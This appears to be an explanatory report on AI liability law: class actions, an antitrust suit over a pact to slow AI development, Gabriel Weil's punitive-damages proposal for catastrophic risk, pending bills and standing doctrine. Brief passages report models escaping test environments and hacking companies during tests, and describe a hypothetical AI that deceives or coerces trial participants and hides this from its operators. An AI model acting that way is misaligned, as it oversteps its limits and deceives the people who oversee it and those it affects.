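The lack of age data is potentially the most damaging of these points, because without that data nobody can compare the pass rates of older and younger applicants to show a disparity. The comparison between employers is weaker evidence. Most applications end in rejection or silence whether or not an employer uses AI, and a tool could disadvantage older people without changing that. Workday and its customers are better placed than a particular applicant to know whether the software scored her.

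Lin has not yet ruled on either request, and a hearing is set for 9 March 2027. After nearly four years, the case has settled important points about who can sue and who can be sued, but no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

### What a class adds and what it cannot

A copyright case against Anthropic shows how much a class can achieve when its members clearly share a complaint. The company had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* described this as a classic case for certification because the downloading had wronged every member of the class. According to the Daily Journal's *Judge certifies class against Anthropic for copyright infringement*, Anthropic objected that it would lose the chance to test individual claims for flaws. Rachel Geman, a lawyer for the authors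 suing Anthropic, answered that few if any of them could afford to sue such a well-funded company alone.

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 a book. An author is unlikely to spend years in court to recover $3,000, but lawyers will invest in a $1.5 billion case because they are paid from what the class recovers. Some authors preferred to pursue their own claims. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025) reports that the journalist John Carreyrou opted out and sued Anthropic and five other companies.

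A class can also afford discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. In *Mobley*, the plaintiffs have used it to learn how Workday's features work and which employers switched them on. An applicant suing alone could request the same documents but would struggle to pay experts to analyse them. Discovery against a frontier developer might reveal internal safety tests. But it covers only evidence relevant to the claims, and judges often order the parties to keep trade secrets confidential.

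Class actions are particularly useful when a group has clearly lost something but its members cannot prove their individual shares. For example, a video platform's moderation software might remove too many videos by Black creators, even though no single creator can prove that her video would otherwise have stayed up. The books in a language model's training data may together contribute a great deal to its revenue, even though any one novel contributes almost nothing. A court that accepted group-wide proof could help both groups, if the law gave them a right to payment. American judges have often been reluctant to rely on statistics for such proof.

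In each of these examples, someone has already suffered a loss. People who face only a possible future disaster have not, and suing as a class does not change that. By statute, procedural rules such as Rule 23 cannot enlarge anyone's substantive rights, and in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the Supreme Court held that every class member needs a concrete injury to recover damages. A class that included everyone alive could therefore share the cost of a case about catastrophic risk, but its members would still have no claim for damages. A 2023 class complaint that asked for a pause in the commercial development of OpenAI's products relied on an alleged past loss, the taking of the plaintiffs' personal data.

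Companies can also keep people from forming a class. Many terms of service require customers to take disputes to private arbitration individually, and the Supreme Court has generally enforced such clauses since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Customers with small losses then usually drop the matter.

### Which AI disputes reach federal judges

Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, examined what American litigation over AI has been about. They searched the US government's online collection of federal court opinions for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and kept those with the search terms in the first ten pages. The last search, in April 2026, found 727 opinions. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559. The team developed categories by reading small batches together, had GPT-5 sort the remaining opinions,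 and checked a random sample of 50 by hand.

| Subject | Opinions | Share of 559 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in the legal process itself, such as error-filled court papers | 217 | 39% |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24% |
| Consumer protection, including misled investors | 86 | 15% |
| Data protection | 43 | 8% |
| Negligence and other harmful conduct | 38 | 7% |
| Discrimination and civil rights | 22 | 4% |
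| Competition | 18 | 3% |

In the 342 opinions that were not about the legal process, individuals were plaintiffs in 150, companies in 138, and government bodies in only 21. Companies were defendants in 265. The individual plaintiffs included 37 class-action groups, which relied mostly on consumer protection and privacy law.

To find out which harms were missing from the opinions, the researchers compared them with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and failures. The largest gap was in safety, where the database had 261 incidents of unsafe or failing systems, about 26 per cent of its total. The researchers found no clear counterpart among the legal categories for these incidents, or for the 84 incidents of disinformation, surveillance and influence on a large scale. Discrimination made up about 15 per cent of the incidents but only 22 of the 342 opinions, or 6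 per cent.

Yu and Hutson conclude that what gets litigated depends more on which harms existing law recognises than on where AI does harm. They point out that negligence typically requires actual harm, so near misses are unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. The small number of discrimination cases may have other causes, such as the difficulty of discovering bias in an opaque system.

The safety gap is probably somewhat smaller than it appears from the figures. The database groups incidents by what went wrong with the technology, while courts group cases by legal claim. If a self-driving car hits someone because its software failed, the database may list the incident as a safety failure and the court as a negligence case. The search also missed opinions that refer only to an "algorithm", cases that settled before a judge wrote an opinion, and state court cases, including some of the suits over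 injuries blamed on chatbots. But a wider search would mostly find more people who had already been hurt, so it would not undermine the explanation for the absence of near misses.

### A lawsuit against slowing down

Class actions can also penalise AI companies for caution. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

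The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not agree to compete less. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the companies publicly agreed to "pace the frontier". The plaintiffs say subscribers get less for their money if models improve more slowly than they would have under competition.

Antitrust law gives such plaintiffs a strong incentive to sue, because they can recover three times their loss. Suppose a slowdown makes a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 less, and ten million people subscribe. No one would sue over $2, but the class would lose $20 million a month and could claim $60 million for each month. The law also allows an injunction against a threatened loss, so subscribers can sue before the models fall behind.

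The plaintiffs still face serious obstacles. They have to prove an agreement, and public support for an essay may not amount to one. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that alleging that competitors behaved alike is not enough. The plaintiffs must also show that slower progress made their subscriptions worse, though some subscribers might prefer a safer model that arrives later.

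The companies did not immediately comment on the suit, and no formal answer or ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Earlier statements suggest that the companies disagreed about the legal risk. Amodei's essay acknowledged possible antitrust problems and called for a narrow government waiver for some safety discussions. Altman wrote that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

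Arguing that the slowdown is good for the public may not help the AI companies much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, claiming that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The companies could reply that a shared safety standard differs from a ban on price competition, and courts have accepted many industry standards. An agreement only to slow progress would be harder to defend.

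Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, says that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies control safety through self-serving private agreements. He does not present the case as an attack on safety, and his clients do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They reasonably argue that companies should not decide alone how fast a technology develops, especially when a slowdown might also protect those companies from new competitors. But federal help looks unlikely. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Trump has rejected calls for regulation and that Senator Josh Hawley has ruled out supporting an exemption.

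The people whom a slowdown might protect have no equivalent claim. A subscriber can point to a product and the price she pays for it, but someone who fears a catastrophe has no such loss to plead. That person could not sue the companies if they abandoned their plans to slow down. She could ask to submit a brief if the case continues, but the companies could settle without her consent.

A company that slows down on its own avoids the problem, because antitrust law forbids agreements and does not require anyone to innovate quickly. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused training in September after its agents had again escaped a test environment. But a company that acts alone may lose customers to competitors that don't slow down, which is why Amodei wanted companies to act together.

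## Using damages for small accidents to deter large ones

Antitrust law may stop AI companies from agreeing to slow down, but liability for damages is supposed to give each company its own reason to be careful. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its models cause will take precautions even without an agreement, and its competitors face the same liability. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants to extend this incentive to disasters too large for anyone to pay for, by adding a charge for the risk of such a disaster to the damages for small accidents.

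### Why ordinary damages do not deter catastrophes

Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a test that would remove a 1 per cent chance of an accident costing other people $500 million. The expected harm is $5 million, so the test is worth running. A developer that will never have to pay for the accident saves $2 million by skipping the test, while one that will have to pay saves money on average by running it. Making the developer pay for harm to outsiders, which economists call an externality, leads it to count that harm as its own cost.

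Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay, a limit known as the judgment-proof problem. If a company has $10 billion in assets and insurance, and a court values each life at $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators use, the company can pay for a thousand deaths. Damages for a million deaths would be $10 trillion, but the company would go bankrupt and still pay only $10 billion, so it has no financial reason to prefer the smaller disaster to the larger one.

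After human extinction there would be no court and nobody to sue. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagines a company with a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected gain is $50 billion. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, the expected loss to humanity is $80 billion. The owners would die too, but their deaths are a tiny part of that loss, so the bet may look good to them even though it is bad for the world.

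### Weil's proposal

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes changes to American tort law, the law of civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. Developers of advanced AI would be liable for the harm it causes even if they had been careful, and they would have to carry insurance. After an accident that could easily have been much worse, they would also pay punitive damages (money awarded beyond compensation, to punish or deter) that reflect the larger risk.

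The usual basis for an accident claim is negligence, which requires the victim to identify a reasonable precaution that the defendant failed to take. That is hard when nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe. Negligence also leaves out some decisions that create risk. When a driver hits a pedestrian, Weil points out, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. A court might similarly ask whether a developer had tested its model properly, but probably not whether the developer should have built it at all.

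Product liability is called strict because the victim need not prove carelessness. But an American plaintiff who claims a design was defective usually has to show that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury, which is difficult for much the same reasons. The rules also apply only to commercial sellers, so they do not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use.

Weil therefore relies on strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. The rule goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, argues in Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that a lawyer could use the rule against a company whose software escapes from an isolated test environment. The rule does not cover activities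 in common usage, which could exempt ordinary chatbots. Desai sees a stronger case where a model runs out of control and most people have no access to it. Weil thinks courts could extend the rule to advanced AI without departing far from existing law, but he does not expect them to do so by default.

Weil illustrates how the punitive damages would work with an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its operators. The drug makes the participants ill, and they sue. The operators did not want the system to pursue its goal this way, and they could not have been sure beforehand that this problem would come to light through such a limited accident.

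In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, that one plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, meaning the probability of each one multiplied by its size.
- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation. CT is all the compensable harm that the defendant's conduct could be expected to cause, so CP ÷ CT is the plaintiff's share of it.
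- EP measures how closely the catastrophic risk is linked to the plaintiff's kind of injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable harms.

Because of the last two terms, damages are highest for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. A system that makes patients ill by deceiving them may have the same flaw as one that would deceive its operators for a larger purpose, so EP would be high. EP would be much lower if the patients had fallen ill because the system misread a decimal point.

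Weil (2024) gives figures for the example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so N is $2 billion. Each participant suffered a hundredth of the compensable harm, so each receives a hundredth of N, or $20 million, in punitive damages in addition to the $100,000.

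Damages of this size deter the company enough only if an accident of this kind was certain to happen. If the chance was 10 per cent, the company could have expected to pay just $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. Weil's definition of CT can correct for this because it refers to the harm expected beforehand. A 10 per cent chance of $10 million in injuries is an expected harm of $1 million. Each participant's $100,000 is a tenth of that, so each would receive $200 million and the company would pay $20 billion. However, Weil suggests that courts could in practice estimate CT from the harm the system has actually done, which is easier to establish but removes the correction.

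### How large the damages would be

If every warning incident is alike, the formula with its correction reduces to a short rule:

damages = (probability of catastrophe × loss) ÷ probability of a compensable warning incident

The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell have long made a similar argument about ordinary wrongs. If a company has to pay for the harm it causes only one time in four, it should pay four times the harm when it does.

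Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion. The table applies the rule to that loss.

| Chance of extinction | Expected loss | Chance of a warning incident | Damages after the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $800 million | 10% | $8 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | $800 million | 1% | $80 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | 10% | $800 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | 1% | $8 trillion |

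A large company might be able to pay $8 billion, and could perhaps insure against it, since Weil says in the AXRP interview that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. No company can pay $8 trillion. Weil concedes that if the risk is great enough, the award for the near miss will itself be too big to collect, and so subject to the same judgment-proof problem.

The proposal can be worth having even where it falls well short of full deterrence. If a company with $500 billion to lose faced the award in the bottom row, it would have a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, an expected cost of $5 billion. That is only a sixteenth of the $80 billion it ought to bear, but probably far more than it would expect to pay today for a risk that has hurt nobody.

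The figures depend heavily on how one values a life. American tort awards for a death tend to be lower than the regulators' figure, largely because they leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it. Weil would include that value. Counting the people who would otherwise have been born later would make every number in the table larger, and more of them would exceed what any company could pay.

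### Catastrophes that give no warning

Weil's method works only if companies expect a smaller accident before a large one, though the smaller accident does not have to happen. If the rule is clear in advance, companies may try so hard to avoid the damages that nobody ever pays them. But if a developer is confident that its model will either behave well or cause an irreversible disaster, the threat of a lawsuit over a smaller accident won't deter it.

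Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, raised this with Weil about very capable systems that would do serious damage only when they could get away with it. Weil replied that some systems will care only about a narrow task and not mind being caught, while others will attempt something ambitious and fail, harming a few people. Even if one system would give no warning, a slightly different version might, and the developer could not be sure which version it had built. He accepts that some kinds of catastrophe may still come without near misses and would need other policies.

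The incidents of 2026 support his claim about how often models misbehave. Besides the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, LawAI notes that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during tests in May, and that investigators are looking into tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour. But few of these seem to have done much damage, and the proposal depends on someone who has suffered a loss being willing to sue. Hugging Face chose not to sue, though it might have if billions of dollars had been at stake.

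Deliberate misuse may produce fewer useful warnings. If a terrorist asks a model for help with a virus and fails to make it, nobody falls ill, so there is no plaintiff, even though the model was just as dangerous as if he had succeeded.

A developer could also try to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. For example, it might forbid customers to use its model in clinical trials, or train the model not to commit petty frauds that victims would notice. Weil's formula is meant to make this pointless. Halving the chance of a warning incident doubles the damages when one occurs, so the expected payment stays the same until the developer eliminates such incidents entirely.

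That protection disappears when the award exceeds what the company can pay. The company with $500 billion cannot lose more than that, whether the court awards $8 trillion or $16 trillion. If it cuts the chance of an incident from 1 per cent to half a per cent but doubles the harm an incident would cause, its expected payment falls from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, and the world is no safer. Weil worries about this kind of gaming. He would counter it by weighting damages towards the accidents most closely linked to catastrophe, but a court would have to estimate that link.

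### What a jury would have to estimate

Juries are used to calculating compensation for illness or lost wages, but not to estimating the probability that a model would have killed everyone. Weil suggests relying on model evaluations, the tests that developers and outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research use to look for dangerous abilities and behaviour. For each route to catastrophe, some tests would estimate the probability that the model is capable of it, and others the probability that a capable model would take it. If each probability is one in a thousand, the risk from that route is one in a million. Adding up the expected harm from the tested routes gives a minimum for N, because there may be others that nobody thought to test.

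The jury would have to estimate the risk from the developer's position at the time of the decision to train or release the model. It should not raise its estimate simply because the accident happened, or lower it because the model has since been withdrawn, but it could use the accident as evidence of what the developer ought to have known. Even experts would find these distinctions difficult to apply.

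The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a more mechanical rule to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Under his rule, damages grow with the number of items an incident satisfies on a list of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds the list arbitrary and doubts that it would limit discretion much, since many of its items are matters of degree. He would welcome a simple formula that tracked the real risk, but does not think one exists yet.

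One of Weil's two replies to the charge that courts cannot estimate such odds is that regulators need the same estimate, at least implicitly, to decide how strict their rules should be, and they have to make it earlier and with less information. This is partly right, but a regulator can decide that developers should protect a dangerous model from thieves without choosing between odds of one in a million and one in 100 million. Under Weil's formula, that choice changes the damages a hundredfold.

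His other reply is that juries may make large errors as long as they do not lean in one direction, because companies would still expect to pay about the right amount. But companies that could go bankrupt would expect to pay less, because they pay in full when the jury guesses too low but not when it guesses too high. Suppose the right award is $8 billion, and a jury is equally likely to award $2 billion or $14 billion. A company with $10 billion would pay either $2 billion or $10 billion, an average of $6 billion.

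### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, not ordinary carelessness. Weil wants to drop this requirement because compensation can be too low to deter a company even when no one was malicious or reckless. Polinsky and Shavell's economic argument supports the same change, but courts have not adopted it, and Weil thinks they are unlikely to adopt his proposal either. Many judges see punitive damages as an expression of disapproval, which is hard to justify against a company that took reasonable care. A state legislature could change the rule.

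The US Constitution limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims against a customer after a road accident, exposing him to a judgment well above his policy limit. The Utah courts awarded him and his wife $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that the punitive award violated due process, and that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be lawful. Utah's highest court then reduced the punitive damages to about $9 million.

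The participants in Weil's clinical trial would receive 200 times their compensation. At a ratio of nine to one, each would get $900,000 instead of $20 million, and the company would pay $90 million, less than 5 per cent of the $2 billion value of the risk. The single-digit ratio is not an absolute rule, because the Court left room for higher multiples where a particularly egregious act causes only a small economic loss. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it had upheld an award more than 500 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage than it did.

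*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) may be a greater obstacle. An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case, though it may consider the danger to others when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. The Court accepted that potential harm can affect the size of an award, by which it meant potential harm to the plaintiff.

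Almost all the harm in Weil's N would fall on people who are not parties to the lawsuit. If the chance of extinction is one in a million and a life is worth $10 million, a plaintiff's own expected loss from extinction is $10. Weil argues that a statute would help by giving companies fair notice of the damages they could face. A statute would do that, but the majority in *Philip Morris* also objected that a defendant cannot properly defend itself against claims about harm to people who are not in the case. A legislature might do better by sending the money to the public instead of the plaintiff. Weil suggests putting part of it into an AI safety fund. If most of the award went there, it would look more like a fine than damages, and the state could reasonably collect it itself.

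### Liability, regulation and insurance

In a 2024 article for Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should play an important but secondary role, filling gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. They doubted that it could deal with very large harms. They also worried that strict liability would hold back useful innovation, that courts would develop the law too slowly, and that some developers would ignore the threat of damages because they did not believe in the danger.

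Weil answers that strict liability discourages a project only when its risks exceed its benefits. If AI benefits society in ways that developers cannot charge for, he would rather governments subsidise those benefits directly than let companies impose risks on others. He agrees that courts could take too long to settle the rules, and wants legislators to do so before the first case. To deal with developers who do not believe in the danger, he would require insurance that increases with a model's abilities. A developer would then have to persuade an insurer that its model was safe, or find investors willing to provide the money.

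Van der Merwe and his co-authors accept that strict liability gives developers a reason to look for unknown precautions, because a developer benefits from any discovery that reduces the harm it will have to pay for. Regulators, and courts applying the negligence standard, can require known precautions but give companies little reason to look for new ones. However, a regulator can act before an accident and does not depend on the company's ability to pay, which is why Shavell favours regulation over liability where defendants cannot cover the harm.

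Compulsory insurance is meant to make companies pay for risk before any accident, but it has the same weakness as liability. An insurer that has sold a $10 billion policy loses the same amount whether the damage is $10 billion or $10 trillion, so its premium will not reflect the difference. California and New York, among other states, do not let companies insure against punitive damages. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that insurers have also become more reluctant to cover AI. If no insurer will sell a policy, the insurance requirement becomes a ban for any developer that cannot raise the money itself.

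Van der Merwe and his co-authors suggested the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a possible model. It requires operators of nuclear plants to buy insurance but caps their liability. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if regulators know how to make the technology safe, as they do with nuclear power. He argues that AI developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) starts from the judgment-proof problem and gives the state a larger role. The government would insure developers against catastrophe and charge them a compulsory fee based on the risk. It would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and use a scoring method that rewards honest answers. The fees would help pay for safety research. Trout argues that this would make better use of what developers privately know and show them more clearly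 which risks to reduce.

Weil had already argued against a similar idea, a tax on risky models. He says that every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but two models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. If a government could measure that danger in advance, it could simply decide which models to allow. More is known about the danger after an accident. But Weil's own insurance requirement also needs someone to price the risk in advance. Trout's fee also has the advantage that a company would pay it even if its model never had a small accident.

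This approach does not cover some harms. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil says that AI-generated misinformation and election interference are unlikely to lead to a claim. A court also could not hold a developer responsible for publishing research that helped competitors catch up and so made the leading companies rush. Foreign developers may have few assets in the country where they do harm, and governments often exempt themselves from liability. Damages also do little to fund safety research that every company could use for free.

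### The law in December 2026

The Trump administration has embraced liability as an alternative to new rules. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026), Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks consider existing liability laws more effective than regulation. Legal experts told her that those laws may be too weak, and that few precedents determine how careful a developer must be or how it shares responsibility with customers who use its model. In late October, Weil set out three changes to the law in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026).

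The cases now before American courts mostly concern chatbots, and an important question is whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed the company's chatbot for her son's suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* treats the case as a sign that courts are beginning to apply product liability to AI. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the claim proceed over defects in the app, but not over the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. According to Factkeepers, the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT may have told their daughter to stop taking her medication and that she died as a result.

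Three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025 are closer to the problem of misuse. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss them. The company argues that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one. A developer whose model had helped someone make a biological weapon could raise both defences. If courts accept them, Weil's punitive damages would rarely be available in cases of misuse, because a plaintiff who cannot win compensation cannot win punitive damages either.

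Congress has several proposals before it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems, open to individuals, classes, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Under the bill, developers would be judged on whether they put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, a test that resembles negligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

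Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further. Wu says in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and according to Stanciuc it would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. That is close to the first part of Weil's proposal. Liability legislation has better prospects since the midterm elections, because Democrats will control both chambers from January and are preparing liability bills (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026).

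A bill written for state legislatures addresses catastrophe directly. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the model *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. It would declare frontier AI an abnormally dangerous activity and make developers strictly liable if a model causes any of the following:

- 100 or more deaths
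- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

Deaths and injuries can come from one event or build up over twelve months. The draft applies to companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, a number left in brackets so that each state can set its own. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the whole loss and could then recover a share from the others. Businesses that only use the model would not be liable under the Act. A company that releases a model's weights, the files that anyone can use to run or alter it, would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

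The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), emphasises that victims cannot prove negligence when the laboratory holds the evidence and won't release it. The Act would remove that obstacle and override terms of service that force people into arbitration, but it would not solve the judgment-proof problem. A hundred deaths at $10 million each come to $1 billion, which a large developer could pay, so the Act should deter disasters of about that size. After a million deaths, claimants would be suing a bankrupt company. The Act requires no insurance and provides no damages for near misses. Weil's hundred trial participants could not use it, because their injuries would fall below its threshold.

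A companion bill covers smaller harms. It treats the developer as the manufacturer of its model and gives courts factors for deciding whether a model is defective, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026).

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, which settles for Europe the question that OpenAI disputes in Florida. Victims must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive also stops member states from capping a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items, which the 1985 law allowed.

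The EU's Product Liability Directive keeps a defence that could matter a great deal for frontier models. Unless a member state has decided otherwise, a manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Only natural persons can claim, and only for losses such as death, injury, or damage to their property or data. The directive has no equivalent of Weil's punitive damages, so the manufacturer owes nothing under it for a near miss that injures no one.

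The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, covering fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the harmful output. A rejected job applicant could have used it, although the product rules do not cover her loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so such claims are left to the differing rules of 27 countries.

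## Suing before the harm occurs in US federal courts

Weil's punitive damages would still require that somebody be hurt first. A claimant can ask for an injunction before any harm occurs, so an injunction could prevent a catastrophe altogether. But lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubt that anyone could sue in advance to stop an AI catastrophe, even though executives of AI companies say that their technology might one day threaten humanity. In federal court, the main obstacle is standing.

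### The *Lujan* test

Article III of the US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court has long taken this to mean that a claimant needs a personal stake in the outcome. The US Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) is the usual source for the test, which has three parts:

- The claimant has suffered an injury, or will soon suffer one, that is concrete and affects her personally. Lawyers call this an injury in fact.
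- The defendant's conduct causes the injury, rather than the independent action of someone outside the case.
- A ruling in the claimant's favour would probably remedy or prevent the injury.

In *Lujan*, a conservation group wanted federal agencies to consult wildlife officials before funding projects abroad. Two of its members had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka, where they said such projects threatened crocodiles, elephants and leopards. They hoped to go back, but the Court held that a hope of returning some day did not make the injury imminent. Justice Kennedy, who agreed with the result, acknowledged that it might seem trivial to require the members to buy plane tickets before suing.

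The Court added that standing is particularly hard to show when the government regulates, or fails to regulate, someone other than the claimant. Anyone who sued a federal agency for failing to regulate AI developers would face this difficulty. Suing a developer directly avoids it, but if the feared disaster requires a terrorist to misuse the model, the developer can argue that the terrorist would be the cause.

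### How likely the harm must be

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they often spoke to people abroad whom they thought the government was likely to monitor. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs' claim did not meet this test because it assumed that the government would target their contacts, use this law rather than another power, get a court's approval, manage to intercept the conversations, and pick up the plaintiffs' side of them. Some plaintiffs had paid to travel abroad and talk in person, but the Court said that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending.

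A fear of an AI-assisted epidemic depends on a similar chain of events. Someone has to want to cause one, choose this developer's model, get past its safeguards, succeed in making the virus, and spread it far enough to reach the claimant. If each of the five steps had a 50 per cent chance of happening once the previous ones had, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent.

The *Clapper* plaintiffs also could not know what the government was doing. A few months after they lost, Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the government was using the law on a large scale. People worried about a model inside a laboratory know just as little, and they generally cannot demand internal documents until a judge has found that they have standing.

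The Court has since described a test that is easier to meet. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), an anti-abortion group feared prosecution under an Ohio law against false statements about election candidates. A unanimous Court said a future injury is enough if it is certainly impending or there is a "substantial risk" that it will occur. The group met the test because it planned to repeat statements that had already led to a complaint against it. The Court has never said what probability makes a risk substantial.

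In 2024, a federal judge in New York applied this test to a language model when two news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet, sought an injunction against OpenAI. According to JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets’ copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024), Judge McMahon found no substantial risk that ChatGPT would reproduce their articles word for word, because its training data came from so many sources that ChatGPT was unlikely to copy any specific article. ChatGPT may well have been certain to copy somebody's article, but the two publishers had to show a risk to their own.

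In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court distinguished between suing for damages and suing for an injunction. The credit agency TransUnion had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court held that the 1,853 people whose reports had been sent to businesses with this warning could recover damages. TransUnion had not sent businesses the warning about the other 6,332, and the Court held that a risk that has not materialised is not an injury for which a court can award damages. It accepted that someone exposed to a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can seek an injunction, and left open whether distress at learning of a risk could support a claim for damages.

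After *TransUnion*, a person cannot claim damages in federal court merely because a developer exposed her to a danger that then passed. She may be able to seek an injunction while the danger lasts, and her chances are much better if it is aimed at her. In April 2026 a woman asked a California state court for protection from an ex-boyfriend who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing. The woman sued over the danger one man posed to her, which OpenAI could reduce by blocking a single account.

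### When everyone faces the same harm

Federal courts also refuse to hear "generalised grievances", which are complaints that a claimant shares with the public at large. The Endangered Species Act allows "any person" to sue over violations. In *Lujan*, the Court held that Congress could not give everyone standing by declaring that everyone has a right to see the government obey the law.

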